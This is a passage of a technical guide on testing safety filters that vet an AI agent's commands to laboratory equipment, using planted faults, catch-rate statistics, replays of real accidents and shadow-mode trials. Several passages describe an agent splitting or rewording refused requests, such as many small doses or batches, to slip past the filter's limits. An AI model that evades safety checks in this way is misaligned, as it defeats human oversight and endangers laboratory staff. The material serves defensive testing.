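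| Mutant of the jacket rule | Tests at 20 and 200 °C | Tests at 79, 80 and 81 °C |
|---|---|---|
| No limit at all | Killed at 200 | Killed at 81 |
| At most 800 °C | Killed at 200 | Killed at 81 |
| At most 180 °C | Alive | Killed at 81 |
| At most 85 °C | Alive | Killed at 81 |
| At most 75 °C | Alive | Killed at 79 and 80 |
| Below 80 °C | Alive | Killed at 80 |
| Exactly 80 °C | Killed at 20 | Killed at 79 |

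The widely spaced tests score 43% and the others 100%. Any upper limit from 20 °C to just under 200 °C gives the right verdict at both 20 and 200 °C, so the widely spaced tests catch only huge errors, such as a limit of 800 °C. They would miss a limit that someone raised to 85 °C for one experiment and forgot to change back.

"Below 81 °C" is an equivalent mutant if the thermostat accepts only whole degrees. If it accepts tenths, the mutant allows 80.5 °C, which the original rule forbids, so the laboratory should add a test at 80.1 °C.

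Detecting a deleted rule needs a different kind of test, because four rules apply to every dose. A request that breaks all four is a poor test, since if someone deletes the stirrer rule, the other three still block the request and the test still passes. Each blocked request should therefore break only one rule, as in these six tests.

| Test | Rate (mL/min) | Stirrer (rpm) | Total volume (mL) | Contents (°C) | Right verdict |
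|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dose | 4 | 250 | 750 | 65 | Pass |
| Every value at its limit | 5 | 200 | 800 | 60 | Pass |
| Slightly too fast | 5.1 | 250 | 750 | 65 | Block |
| Stirrer slightly too slow | 4 | 199 | 750 | 65 | Block |
| Slightly too full | 4 | 250 | 801 | 65 | Block |
| Slightly too cold | 4 | 250 | 750 | 59 | Block |

If the stirrer rule disappears, only the fourth test fails, which also helps locate the fault. If someone raises the minimum speed to 220 rpm, only the second test fails. The keep-stirring rule depends on time, so its tests should try to stop the stirrer 29 and 31 minutes after a dose ends.

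A test can run a rule without detecting faults in it. In *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice*, Laaber, Ali and colleagues (2024) studied the software that checks patient records at the Cancer Registry of Norway. They made 2,279 mutants (faulty versions) of its 113 rules, for example by swapping "and" with "or" or shifting a date by a day, and compared five programs that generate tests automatically. One program ran as many rules as any other during its hour of generating tests, but the ten tests it saved detected none of the mutants. Three others saved 43 to 50 tests each and detected 96% of the mutants of one type of rule and all the mutants of the other type. Laaber and colleagues suspect that ten tests were too few. They also caution that such mutants are fairly easy to detect, so a high score is less impressive than it sounds.

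A more basic problem was that nobody had written down the right verdict for each randomly generated record. A laboratory could store the filter's own verdicts and use them to detect later changes, but if the rate limit were already wrong, the tests would pass with the wrong limit. For the reactor, the right verdicts should come from the chemist and the hazard review.

Even a perfect mutation score does not show whether rules are missing. Before the hazard review, the laboratory's tests could have killed every mutant of the four original rules without trying to stop the stirrer during a dose.

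### When the same people write the checks and the faults

A tester who chooses faults with the existing checks in mind will tend to choose faults those checks can catch. *Text2NGAC* (2026) is a clear example from access control, which governs who may see or change which records. Its developers used language models to turn written policies into access rules, then built a checker to find errors in those rules. They planted eight kinds of fault, each aimed at one of the checker's own tests.

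On two of the four sets of documents, the checker missed every planted permission that no sentence in the policy supported. Requiring each rule to record the sentence it came from raised detection of this fault from 0% to 100%. With that change, the checker caught 915 of 918 planted faults. The three it missed were all in a rule where it had already found an error, so planting them did not change its results. A laboratory should therefore fix any failing test before it plants new faults.

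The developers then planted four kinds of error that their translation software had made. The checker caught between 96.7% and 99.2% of three kinds, but only 11 of 120 (9.2%) of the fourth, in which a permission for one item, such as a patient's identification number, became a permission for the whole record containing it. The altered rule was well formed, named its source and conflicted with nothing. The equivalent on the reactor would be a careless edit to an exception that allows one reagent to be added to cold contents, so that it covers all reagents.

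That fault is also among the most harmful, since it allows something that the policy forbids. The checker caught 593 of the 597 planted faults that only blocked legitimate access, but just 69 of the 183 subtle faults that widened access. A single overall score would hide this difference, so a laboratory should count missed hazards separately from false rejections. The developers also tried a simple remedy that flags any rule whose source sentence names something more specific than the rule does. It found 114 of the 120 faults and sent 2.3% to 5.3% of the sound rules to a person for review.

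### Sixteen bugs in a robot laboratory

Wattoo and colleagues had a collaborator plant the faults when they tested RABIT, their filter at the University of British Columbia. They drew its rules from recorded commands, conversations with researchers, and checks in the laboratory's scripts. Eleven rules were general enough for most self-driving laboratories. For example, an arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, a door may not close on an arm, and a heater may run only with a non-empty container inside. Four rules were specific to the laboratory. One required a container to hold solid before liquid was added, and three concerned the centrifuge.

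Each rule was a condition that had to hold before an action. The researcher entered each device as a container, a robot arm, a dosing system or an "action device" such as a heater or shaker, and this category determined which general rules applied to it.

Wattoo and colleagues first verified that the rules worked as written by staging unsafe actions designed to break each one. RABIT caught all of them. Then the collaborator, playing an inexperienced programmer, edited the experiment scripts by adding, deleting or changing a line or two, but could not move any equipment. RABIT caught eight of the 16 bugs this produced. The paper describes four causes of the misses, three of which have come up already. The new one is a collision between two arms.

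| What happened | Why there was no alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One arm hit another | The arms had no shared coordinates, and converting between them gave an average error of 3 cm | Move one arm at a time, or put a virtual wall between them |
| An arm worked on without its vial | The gripper had no pressure sensor, and no camera watched it | None |
| A vial in the gripper hit the platform | The check counted the size of the arm but not of the vial | Include the vial |
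| An arm skipped a move it could not make | The arm ignored the command and reported no error | Run the commands in the simulator |

A better calculation alone could fix only one of the four faults, the vial that hit the platform. Detecting the missing vial required a sensor, and detecting the skipped move required the arm to report its failure. Wattoo and colleagues could not make the measurement needed to prevent the collision between arms, so they used a cautious rule instead. The rule worked, but it reduced permissiveness because two arms could no longer move freely in the same space.

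Skipping a move can cause a collision. Suppose a script sends an arm from A to C by way of B to avoid an obstacle, but a typing error puts B out of reach. The arm skips B, goes straight from A to C and hits the obstacle. The simulator found this problem by calculating the arm's path.

After the changes to its rules and calculations, RABIT caught 12 of the 16 bugs, and with the simulator it caught 13. Those 12 included all six that could have broken expensive equipment, four of the six that could have damaged the surroundings or cheap objects, the one that could have broken glassware, and one of the three that would only have wasted chemicals.

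The figures of 12 and 13 come from the same bugs the researchers had used to decide what to fix. They show that the repairs worked, but not how the improved filter would do on new bugs. The only result for bugs the filter's developers had not yet seen is eight of 16. To test the improved version on unseen bugs, a second collaborator could have planted 16 new ones in it. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating the detection rate as the likelihood of catching unsafe behaviour in real use.

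RABIT raised no false alarms in these tests, which is encouraging, but the false-alarm rate cannot be calculated without a count of the safe commands it checked.

### From the simulator to the real equipment

Testing whether a filter stops a dangerous command means sending that command, which is risky if the filter fails. Wattoo and colleagues therefore tested in three stages. One stage used a simulator, which was fast and could not damage anything but was the least accurate of the three. It represented each device as a box and could not test two arms together or an arm carrying a vial.

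The second stage was a mock-up with two inexpensive robot arms and devices made from cardboard or toys. *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a description by Systopia, the university group that built it, lists three workflows of increasing difficulty. In the first, one arm carries a vial through dosing and shaking. In the second, another arm then takes over for heating and stirring. In the third, both arms move at once, each in its own area. Most of the informative misses came from this stage, where a crash damaged only a vial or a piece of cardboard.

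In the last stage, a researcher set up the filter in the real laboratory and tried unsafe actions under supervision, such as lowering the height at which the arm picks up a vial and telling the dosing device to dispense more solid than the vial could hold. RABIT caught every attempt. It added about 0.03 seconds to a command without the simulator and about two seconds with it, which more than doubled the running time. Most of the delay came from the simulator's graphical display, which Wattoo and colleagues planned to bypass.

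A reactor can go through similar stages, each of which reveals faults that the one before cannot.

| Stage | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Filter alone, with invented commands and readings | Wrong numbers, missing conditions, bad handling of missing readings |
| Filter with a simulated reactor | Dangerous sequences, such as a stirrer that stops during a dose |
| Real reactor filled with water, with water as the reagent | Wrong units, slow sensors, a cut-out that does not trip |
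| Real reaction with a small dose and a chemist present | Wrong assumptions about heat and reaction speed |

Testing with real water can catch the unit error described earlier. The filter passes a rate of 1, and if the simulator's author made the same mistake about units, the simulator will show the pump delivering 1 mL/min. With water and a balance, the tester sees 60 grams leave the bottle in a minute.

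Tests just past a limit are also much safer on real equipment than tests far past it. If the filter wrongly passes a request for 81 °C, the jacket ends up one degree too hot, whereas after a request for 200 °C the thermostat may start heating towards that temperature.

Software can search a simulator for dangerous situations that no person has thought of. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020), in *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, planted three safety flaws in a simulated factory cell, such as a laser scanner whose detection zone was too narrow. A search program steered a virtual worker towards risky behaviour and found the resulting collisions more often and sooner than random movements did. It still missed some within the limit of 200 attempts per run, and the researchers stress that simulation cannot replace later physical testing.

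A search like this can also find the same problem repeatedly. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a virtual pedestrian to provoke collisions with a mobile robot. Their best version produced more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. But when they sorted the collisions into up to nine types, both methods found about the same number of types, such as five of the nine in one setting. A laboratory that uses software to search for gaps in its rules should count the different gaps, because 500 ways to overfill the vessel may all come from one error in the volume rule. The researchers also had to design the pedestrian's reward carefully, since such a program can learn to collect reward without exposing new hazards.

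### A checker that reads scripts before they run

In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) planted faults in scripts for the Opentrons OT-2, a common low-cost pipetting robot. Their system includes a checker that compares the whole script with 22 rules before the run. Many of the rules protect the result of the experiment rather than the equipment. For example, a PCR test, which copies DNA to detect it, includes a control well with no DNA. If the robot uses the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then the control, it can carry DNA into the control and ruin the comparison. The script is still valid, and the robot reports no error.

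Setty and colleagues took 11 scripts that they expected to be correct from Opentrons' tutorials and library, and made 13 faulty ones, each with one planted error. Two of the 11 turned out to contain real errors in which the robot reused a tip. The researchers relabelled them, which left 15 faulty scripts and nine correct ones. Published scripts therefore can't be assumed correct, and a laboratory that builds its tests from scripts that have always worked could also label a faulty script as correct.

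They compared three versions of the checker. One searched the scripts for fixed patterns, another used a language model without the rules, and the third used a language model with the rules. They ran both language-model versions with five different models.

| Version | Errors missed, of 15 | Correct scripts flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 5 | 2 |
| Language model without the rules | 0 | 3 with one model, 6 to 8 with the others |
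| Language model with the rules | 0 | 1 to 3 |

The number of false alarms for the patterns, two, was calculated from the published accuracy score. Four of the five errors that the patterns missed could be found only by following the script's logic. In some of these, a loop reused a tip because of a default setting that did not appear in the loop. The fifth was one of the tutorial errors, in a form that the patterns did not cover. Without the rules, the language models found every error but flagged so many correct scripts that researchers might soon have ignored the warnings. GPT-4o flagged ten of the 11 scripts from Opentrons, eight of them correct.

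A filter that checks commands as they arrive does not have to follow loops because it receives each command with its final values. A check before the run can still find an error in the last step before the robot has spent hours on the earlier ones. For safety, this check should supplement the command filter, not replace it, because the laboratory can be in the wrong state even when the script is correct.

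Each of the 13 planted errors tested exactly one rule, so at least nine of the 22 rules had no planted violation, and more if two errors broke the same rule. In a separate test, Setty and colleagues planted eight errors in three scripts, and one of the models found all eight with the rules. Even if those eight errors each broke a different untested rule, one rule would still have no planted violation. The researchers say their test checks whether the software detects violations of its written rules, and they make no claim about other errors. A small laboratory should achieve better coverage, because planting one violation of each of the reactor's six rules takes a few minutes.

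### How much a catch rate proves

RABIT caught 13 of 16 bugs, or 81%, but another 16 bugs of the same kind could easily have given a different figure. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval,

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 13 of 16 it runs from 57% to 93%. For the first result, eight of 16, it runs from 28% to 72%. The 13 of 16 also reused the bugs that had guided the repairs, so even 57% may be too optimistic for new ones. With more tests the interval narrows, and for the 54 of 70 unsafe scenarios that Yang and colleagues' filter caught with human translations it runs from 66% to 85%.

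Setty and colleagues use the Wilson interval for their trials on a real robot. They point out that after five successes in five attempts, the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which would wrongly imply that the system is certain never to fail.

When a filter has missed nothing, there is a quicker way to calculate an upper limit on its miss rate. If it misses a share *q* of dangerous commands, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent ones is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −*q* when *q* is small, this limit is about 3/*n*.

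| Tests without a miss | Share of dangerous commands the filter could still miss |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The language models with the rules missed none of 15 errors, so a true miss rate of nearly 20% is still plausible. If the reactor's agent sent one dangerous command a week, a filter with that miss rate would let one through about every five weeks, compared with about every two years at a miss rate of 1%.

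Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and come from the same mixture of commands as real use. Sending a request for 81 °C 300 times counts as one test, because the filter applies the same rule to the same number each time. Planted faults are also not a sample of real use. In Laaber and colleagues' study, 0.05% of the checks with one type of rule failed in the registry's daily work, compared with 4% to 11% in the generated tests. The higher failure rate is useful for finding faults, since ordinary records would hardly ever trigger a failure, but the results cannot show how often the software goes wrong in daily use.

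The tests at 79, 80 and 81 °C are equally unrepresentative. They can show that a limit is wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often the reactor will be damaged. That estimate would require dangerous commands that arose in real work, and the laboratory's records may contain only a handful. Past commands are also a poor guide if an agent keeps revising a blocked request until a version passes, because it can reach gaps in the rules that ordinary use would seldom reach.

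## Replaying past accidents and ordinary runs

Planted faults test a filter against mistakes that somebody thought of. Dangerous commands from real work are harder to collect, and accident reports describe them most fully. A laboratory can rebuild the events in a report as a list of commands and states, then run the list through its filter offline to see whether the filter would have intervened. It can replay its own uneventful runs in the same way to check for false rejections.

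### From an accident report to a test

A reconstruction takes five steps:

1. List the events in order, with the readings at each point, and mark every entry as recorded, inferred or unknown.
2. Turn each action into the command that an automated laboratory would have sent. Some actions will have no command.
3. Mark the last moment at which a block would have helped.
4. Run the list through the filter with no equipment connected, and note the first refusal and the rule behind it.
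5. If no refusal comes before the mark, note why.

A refusal after the mark counts as a miss because it comes too late to prevent the harm. The rule behind a refusal also matters, since the filter may block the right command for an irrelevant reason. Suppose the reactor's staff replay an accident in which reagent was added to cold contents while the stirrer was turning at 180 rpm, and the stirrer rule refuses the dose. If they replay the commands at 250 rpm, which satisfies that rule, they learn whether any other rule prevents dosing cold contents.

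If no rule fires during the replay of an accident, either a rule is missing or no command or reading would have revealed the hazard. The result depends on which rules the filter includes. For an old accident, a fair choice is the rules that people in that laboratory knew before it happened, written or not. If the staff add a rule they learned from the accident, the filter is bound to pass the replay.

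### A limit that existed only as advice

In January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an explosive compound detonated in a mortar. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two professors in charge had limited the amount anyone could make to 100 mg, but they had told only some students, and only verbally. The students whom investigators interviewed knew of no strict limit and thought they should make "very small amounts", around 200 to 300 mg. Kemsley's *Texas Tech Lessons* (2010) instead reports that the student's adviser had told the students to make no more than 100 mg. The conflict doesn't affect the replay, because a filter enforces a limit whether or not the sender knows about it.

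For about a month, the student and a first-year colleague had made batches of 50 to 300 mg. They needed more material than that for their tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they made a single batch of about 10 grams without consulting the professors. The student broke up the clumps in about half of it with a pestle. It detonated when he came back to stir it once more.

A block would have helped only up to the start of the large batch. After that, the student handled the compound with a mortar and pestle, and there was no command to refuse. In an automated version, the filter would see requests for starting materials, so the rule would have to calculate the most product they could yield and compare it with 100 mg. A request for enough to make 10 grams is 100 times the limit, so the filter would refuse it. Nobody weighed the product on the day, but the filter would refuse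 any amount over 100 mg.

The replay cannot show that 100 mg is the right limit. After the accident, a safety board for the whole research programme recommended 500 mg, which the US Navy considers enough to injure someone but not permanently. The professors at Texas Tech chose 50 mg. All three limits block the 10-gram batch, but in the month of ordinary work before it, 500 mg would have allowed every batch, 100 mg would have blocked the larger ones, and 50 mg would have blocked nearly all of them.

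This case would count as "rule present" only if someone had added the professors' unwritten limit to the filter. A filter built from the laboratory's documents would have lacked that limit and allowed the batch. Before building a filter, a laboratory should ask its experienced members which numerical limits they tell newcomers.

### A batch with nothing left to block

The reactor at T2 Laboratories, a small Florida company that made a petrol additive, exploded on 19 December 2007, killing four people and injuring 32. The Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The operator died, so the investigators inferred several of the steps from the company's written procedure.

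| Point in the batch | What happened | Would a block have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| About 11:00 am | The operator began heating the sealed reactor, which already held all the ingredients for this step | Yes, the reaction had not started |
| 99 °C | The operator started the mixer | Probably, since mixing speeds up the reaction |
| 149 °C | The operator turned off the heating | No, the reaction was now heating itself |
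| 182 °C | The operator started the cooling, but the temperature kept rising | No, the reactor needed the cooling |
| 1:23 pm | A colleague phoned the owners about a cooling problem | There was no command to block |
| 1:33 pm | The reactor burst | There was no command to block |

Above 199 °C a second reaction began, which in the Board's tests heated the mixture by about 1,300 °C per minute. Cooling normally started only 17 °C below this point of no return. A filter that can only refuse commands would have had to act more than two hours before the explosion, when nothing looked wrong.

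The missing rule would be something like "start heating only if the cooling has just passed a test". Whether it would have worked depends on why the cooling failed, which nobody knows. The Board found six faults that could each have disabled the cooling alone. A test of the water flow would reveal a supply valve stuck shut or a blocked pipe. It would not reveal a drain valve that sticks open an hour later, and mineral scale inside the jacket might let the water through but keep the heat in. The replay therefore needs a version for each fault, and the rule would prevent the accident in some versions but not in others. A lower pressure setting on the reactor's relief disk would probably have done more than any rule. The disk was designed to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, and according to the Board, a setting of 75 would probably have relieved the first reaction before the second began.

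T2's owners left out the rule without knowing of the danger. One of them had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel without seeing a runaway, but none went above 193 °C.

### A spark that no log would show

In March 2016 a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hawaii lost an arm when a 50-litre tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded. The gases fed bacteria that produce a raw material for bioplastics. The Chemical Safety Board did not investigate, and the university hired the UC Center for Laboratory Safety. Its *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) traces the ignition to static electricity, which probably discharged between the researcher and the metal housing of the tank's pressure gauge as she switched the gauge off. The fire department had blamed a spark from the gauge's electronics, but the Center found no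 electrical leakage in two gauges of the same make.

Neither kind of spark would appear in a command log. The researcher had reported electric shocks from the tank weeks earlier, but a filter has no reading of those shocks, so it could not detect the ignition hazard.

The researcher filled the tank by hand, so a filter in this laboratory could not have detected the gas mixture. If software had controlled the gas valves, the filter could have calculated the tank's contents from the pressure after each gas. She added the oxygen last, so the last command the filter could usefully have blocked was the one to open the oxygen valve. The Center's investigators state that nobody should store hydrogen and oxygen together in explosive proportions, and a rule against this would have blocked the oxygen every time. The rule would still have allowed the laboratory's older method, which mixed the gases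 only briefly on their way into the culture.

The laboratory came close to having such a rule. In October 2015 the researcher asked, in her notes for a meeting with her supervisor, whether they should keep the oxygen below an explosion limit she had found in several papers. The investigators found no answer to her question.

### The same accidents on the reactor

Few laboratories own a 9,000-litre reactor or a tank of explosive gas, so the original commands rarely fit their equipment. Staff can still replay the pattern of an accident. For the reactor, the patterns are an unreviewed change of quantity, a loss of cooling, and a static spark.

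T2's recipe was to put everything into the vessel cold and then heat it. If the agent tries this on the reactor, the temperature rule blocks the first dose because the contents are at 20 °C. If the cooling fails during a normal dose instead, no rule fires, but the cut-out stops the pump at 85 °C, so both replays end safely.

Changing the quantity reveals a gap in the rules. Suppose the agent wants a more concentrated product and starts with 100 mL of solvent instead of 600 mL. A dose of 150 mL at 5 mL/min, with the stirrer at 250 rpm and the contents at 65 °C, satisfies all six rules. But 100 mL needs only 0.2 kJ to warm by 1 °C, so without cooling the reaction would heat it by 20 °C per minute. The earlier calculation assumed 600 mL and gave an overshoot of 6 °C past the cut-out's trip point. With 100 mL the overshoot is about 31 °C, and the vessel boils over. With 300 mL it is 11 °C, within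 the 15 °C margin. The staff therefore draft a seventh rule, the minimum-volume rule, which allows dosing to start only if the vessel holds at least 300 mL.

The spark leads to a new row in the table of hazards, because the seven that the review listed did not include ignition of the solvent's vapour. No rule can cover this hazard, so the remedies are a ground wire and a flow of nitrogen over the liquid.

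### Where to find cases

The Chemical Safety Board's reports give the most detail. *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson*, which the board published in May 2026, covers an explosion in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024. The safety issues it lists include safe operating limits, which are similar to filter rules. Some universities also post short "lessons learned" notices after their own accidents. These often lack the numbers needed for a full replay, but they can still show the pattern of an accident.

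Published accidents are a small and unusual sample of all laboratory accidents. Gasparotto, Grainca and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing safety and risk mitigation in academic laboratories*, cite 120 accidents in academic settings that the Board recorded between 2001 and 2018. They also cite statistics showing that more than 25% of laboratory staff had been in an accident or suffered an injury that nobody reported. The cases that reach the public tend to be explosions and fires, so a laboratory that tests only on them will have few tests for the minor accidents, such as broken vials and overfilled beakers, that happen every month.

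Near misses help to fill that gap, and all three accidents were preceded by them. About three years before the Texas Tech explosion, another student in the same research groups used the wrong unit and made 30 grams of an explosive, which the professor quickly divided into smaller amounts. Three of T2's first ten batches heated up unexpectedly. The day before the Hawaii explosion, the researcher pressed the button on a gauge of the same make, heard a cracking sound inside a smaller vessel, and found the dishes inside singed. Her supervisor told her not to use that vessel again, but work with the large tank continued.

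A laboratory's own near misses are the easiest cases to reconstruct, because the equipment is still intact and people remember what they did. Writing down the command, the readings and the time takes a few minutes. The filter's log of refusals is another source of cases, especially refusals after which the agent found another way to reach its goal.

### Three crashes in 128,785 commands

Few logs from automated laboratories are public. In 2022, Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues released three months of recordings with their paper *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset*. The recordings came from the Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia, where Wattoo's team later built its filter. The Robotic Arm Dataset holds 128,785 commands of 52 types, sent to robot arms and other devices such as a syringe pump and a dosing balance. The researchers intended it mainly for detecting intruders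 who take control of the equipment.

They watched only 25 of the runs and labelled most of the rest "unknown procedure". Of the 25, they marked three as anomalous, all collisions between a robot arm and another device. The other 22 count as benign, including some that an operator stopped, for example after someone had set out the wrong vials. The dataset therefore offers only three accidents of one kind for testing a safety filter, and none involving overheating, overflow or a wrong reagent.

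Gujarati and colleagues built a detector that learned which commands usually follow one another and flagged runs with unlikely sequences. It caught all three collisions. It also flagged nine of the 22 benign runs when it looked at commands in pairs, four (18%) when it looked at groups of three, and five when it looked at groups of four. Because the test included only three collisions, the true miss rate could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

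A log of commands can also leave out the information a safety test most needs. Two of the 25 runs stopped about a tenth of the way through, one after the balance's door hit an arm and the other after a researcher used the wrong gripper configuration. Their command lists were more than 90% similar on the researchers' measure, which ignored the commands' parameters. The electric current in one arm's joints held more information because it changed with the arm's speed and the weight it carried, and the commands don't include that weight. A laboratory that plans to replay its runs should therefore store the joint-current readings as well as the commands.

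Wattoo and colleagues drew some of their filter's rules from these recordings, so replaying the same recordings could not fairly test those rules. A laboratory needs separate runs for writing rules and for counting false rejections.

### Running a new rule in the shadows

Before enforcing the minimum-volume rule, the reactor's staff want to know how much ordinary work it would stop. They replay the last three months of logs, which contain 240 dosing commands, and the rule blocks 18. The chemist then looks at each blocked command.

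| Refused commands | What was going on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Doses of water to calibrate the pump | False rejection |
| 5 | Trial doses of 5 mL into 150 mL, which could warm the contents by 13 °C at most | False rejection |
| 2 | Doses of 100 mL of reagent into 150 mL | Rightly refused |

The two large doses had caused no trouble because the cooling had worked. The false rejection rate is the share of safe commands that the filter refuses, here 16 of 238, or 6.7%.

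The chemist has to make these judgements, because a command can be unsafe even when no accident follows. The researcher in Hawaii filled the tank 11 times, always with an explosive mixture, and ten of those fillings caused no accident. If the laboratory had replayed those ten through a rule against storing hydrogen with oxygen and counted every refusal of an accident-free run as a mistake, it would have recorded ten false rejections and might have dropped the rule.

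The false rejection rate also depends on which commands are counted. Many commands in the Robotic Arm Dataset only ask a device for its status, such as whether an arm is still moving, and no sensible rule would refuse them. Counting them would make any rule look almost free of false rejections. Even with them counted, a filter that wrongly refused one in 1,000 commands would have interrupted the Hein Lab about 129 times in three months.

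The average false rejection rate of 6.7% also doesn't show when the rejections happened. All 16 came from calibrations and trials with a person in the room. None of the 150 overnight doses was falsely rejected, which by the earlier rule of thumb puts the overnight rate below about 2%. If the 6.7% rate applied overnight and the reactor's agent sent ten doses a night, about half of all nights would include a false rejection.

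Stored logs contain only the readings that someone chose to record, so the next stage is shadow mode, in which the filter checks live commands against the new rule and logs the results without enforcing them. The six existing rules stay in force. Gujarati and colleagues used a simpler arrangement when they installed their recording software. At first, the laboratory's computer still sent commands directly to the devices, and a second computer only logged them. After checking that this worked, the researchers could let the second computer relay the commands to the devices.

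In a month of shadow mode, the minimum-volume rule would refuse four overnight doses, although the stored logs had given no reason to expect these refusals. The next morning, the chemist finds 400 mL in the vessel instead of the recorded 200 mL, because a colleague had added solvent by hand without logging it. Nobody replaying the logs three months later could have discovered this.

In shadow mode, a run continues after a refusal, so later verdicts in that run apply to a situation that the rule would have prevented. The staff should count the first refusal in each run and treat the others as doubtful. A rule in shadow mode also doesn't protect anyone. The laboratory already knows that a large dose into 150 mL is dangerous, so until it enforces the rule, a person should approve any dose into less than 300 mL.

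### Objections to learning from the past

After an accident, it is easy to write a rule that would have prevented only that accident. The Chemical Safety Board cites guidance from chemical engineers that fixing the immediate cause stops only an identical incident, while fixing deeper faults prevents many similar ones. A laboratory can check whether a rule is too narrow by writing it from one case and testing it on another. At Texas Tech, a rule that named only the compound that exploded in 2010 would probably have missed the earlier 30-gram mistake with an already known explosive. A limit on every explosive compound would have caught both. To test the minimum-volume rule, someone who has not read it could write several variations on the accident that prompted it, such as a faster pump or a thicker solvent.

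Reports also leave out details, sometimes because the accident destroyed the records. The fire at T2 burned the records of the later batches, and the students' notebooks at Texas Tech had no dates and did not always give amounts. The investigators in Hawaii reached the scene 13 days after the explosion, after a cleaning company and structural engineers had worked there, and they could not interview the injured researcher. The laboratory can handle such gaps by replaying every plausible version of the accident. If the filter gives the same verdict on all of them, as with the unknown weight at Texas Tech, the gap does not matter. If the verdicts differ, as with T2's cooling, the result is "undetermined", and the laboratory should not count it as a pass.

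For rare and new hazards there may be no accident to replay. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board searched the literature on T2 Laboratories' product and found nothing on the risk of a runaway reaction while making it. The general pattern was known, however, since the Board lists loss of cooling among the common causes of runaway reactions. Replaying general patterns therefore covers more hazards than replaying exact events, but the filter would still miss a reagent that fails in a new way. For those hazards, the laboratory depends on its hazard review and on tests of the chemistry itself.

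The last objection matters most when the sender is an AI agent. A recorded list of commands is a fair test only up to the first refusal, after which the agent would have done something else. If a filter had refused an agent's 10-gram batch at Texas Tech, the agent could have made 100 batches of 100 mg and combined them. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total amount of explosive in the laboratory, not just to each batch.

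A partial answer is to continue the replay in a simulator. The staff load the state at the moment of refusal, give the agent the filter's message, let it carry on, and repeat this perhaps 20 times. For the reactor, the chemist had considered exempting doses of 5 mL or less from the minimum-volume rule because the trial doses were harmless. In the simulator, the agent responds to the refusal of a 100 mL dose by sending 20 doses of 5 mL in a row, and the exemption lets them all through. The staff therefore keep the rule as first written, and anyone calibrating the pump puts 300 mL of water in the vessel first.

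## Keeping the filter simple enough to review

Hazard reviews, planted faults and replayed accidents all tend to add rules. The reactor has already gone from four rules to seven. If a rule set keeps growing, it eventually becomes too long for anyone to read in full, and then nobody can tell what a new rule or exemption will do.

### The argument for a small filter

Nobody can test an agent in every situation it may meet. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to show the level of safety usually required, because dangerous situations are so rare. If a filter keeps the equipment in a safe state whatever the agent does, the agent can be imperfect, but the filter must not fail.

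Errors in the filter are also hard to notice. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that ordinary use does not reveal a fault that permits forbidden actions, because ordinary users do not attempt them. If someone typed 800 °C as the reactor's jacket limit, months of experiments at 65 °C would not expose the mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that protection software needs line-by-line inspection, which works only if the design is small and simple, a principle they called "economy of mechanism".

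A reviewer who wants to vouch for the whole filter has to read all of it and test every case in a limited amount of time, so the filter should be small. It should also be separate from other software, or the reviewer would have to read everything that could alter it. Every command should have to pass through the filter, because the review does not cover commands that take another route.

Anderson (1972) had already reached these conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that were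 demonstrably complete. GCOS III, a commercial operating system, was too large, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. One person reading 1,000 instructions a day would need about a year to get through it.

Anderson also wrote that any programs exempt from the check count as part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. For example, if a calibration script is allowed to drive the reactor's pump directly, the script is part of the filter, and someone has to review it as carefully as the rules.

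The panel had little faith in "tiger teams" that test a system by trying to break into it. Every known attempt had succeeded, but Anderson argued that even a failed attempt would show only that the system's security was unknown. Testing a large filter with planted faults has the same limitation. If the filter is small enough for the tests to cover every case, passing them all means that the code matches the written rules.

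### Simple software in charge of complex software

The computer scientist Lui Sha extended the idea from security to control in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha explains it with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to prove. Sha lets the fast program rearrange the items without adding, changing or deleting any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, whatever errors the fast program makes.

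Sha's Simplex architecture applies this to machines. A complex controller runs the machine, a simple and proven one is kept as a backup, and the software rejects any command that might take the machine beyond the range where the simple controller can recover. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the new flight control software should stay within the limits of a second controller based on the older 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The reactor has a crude version of this, with the agent as the complex controller and the pump cut-out as the simple one.

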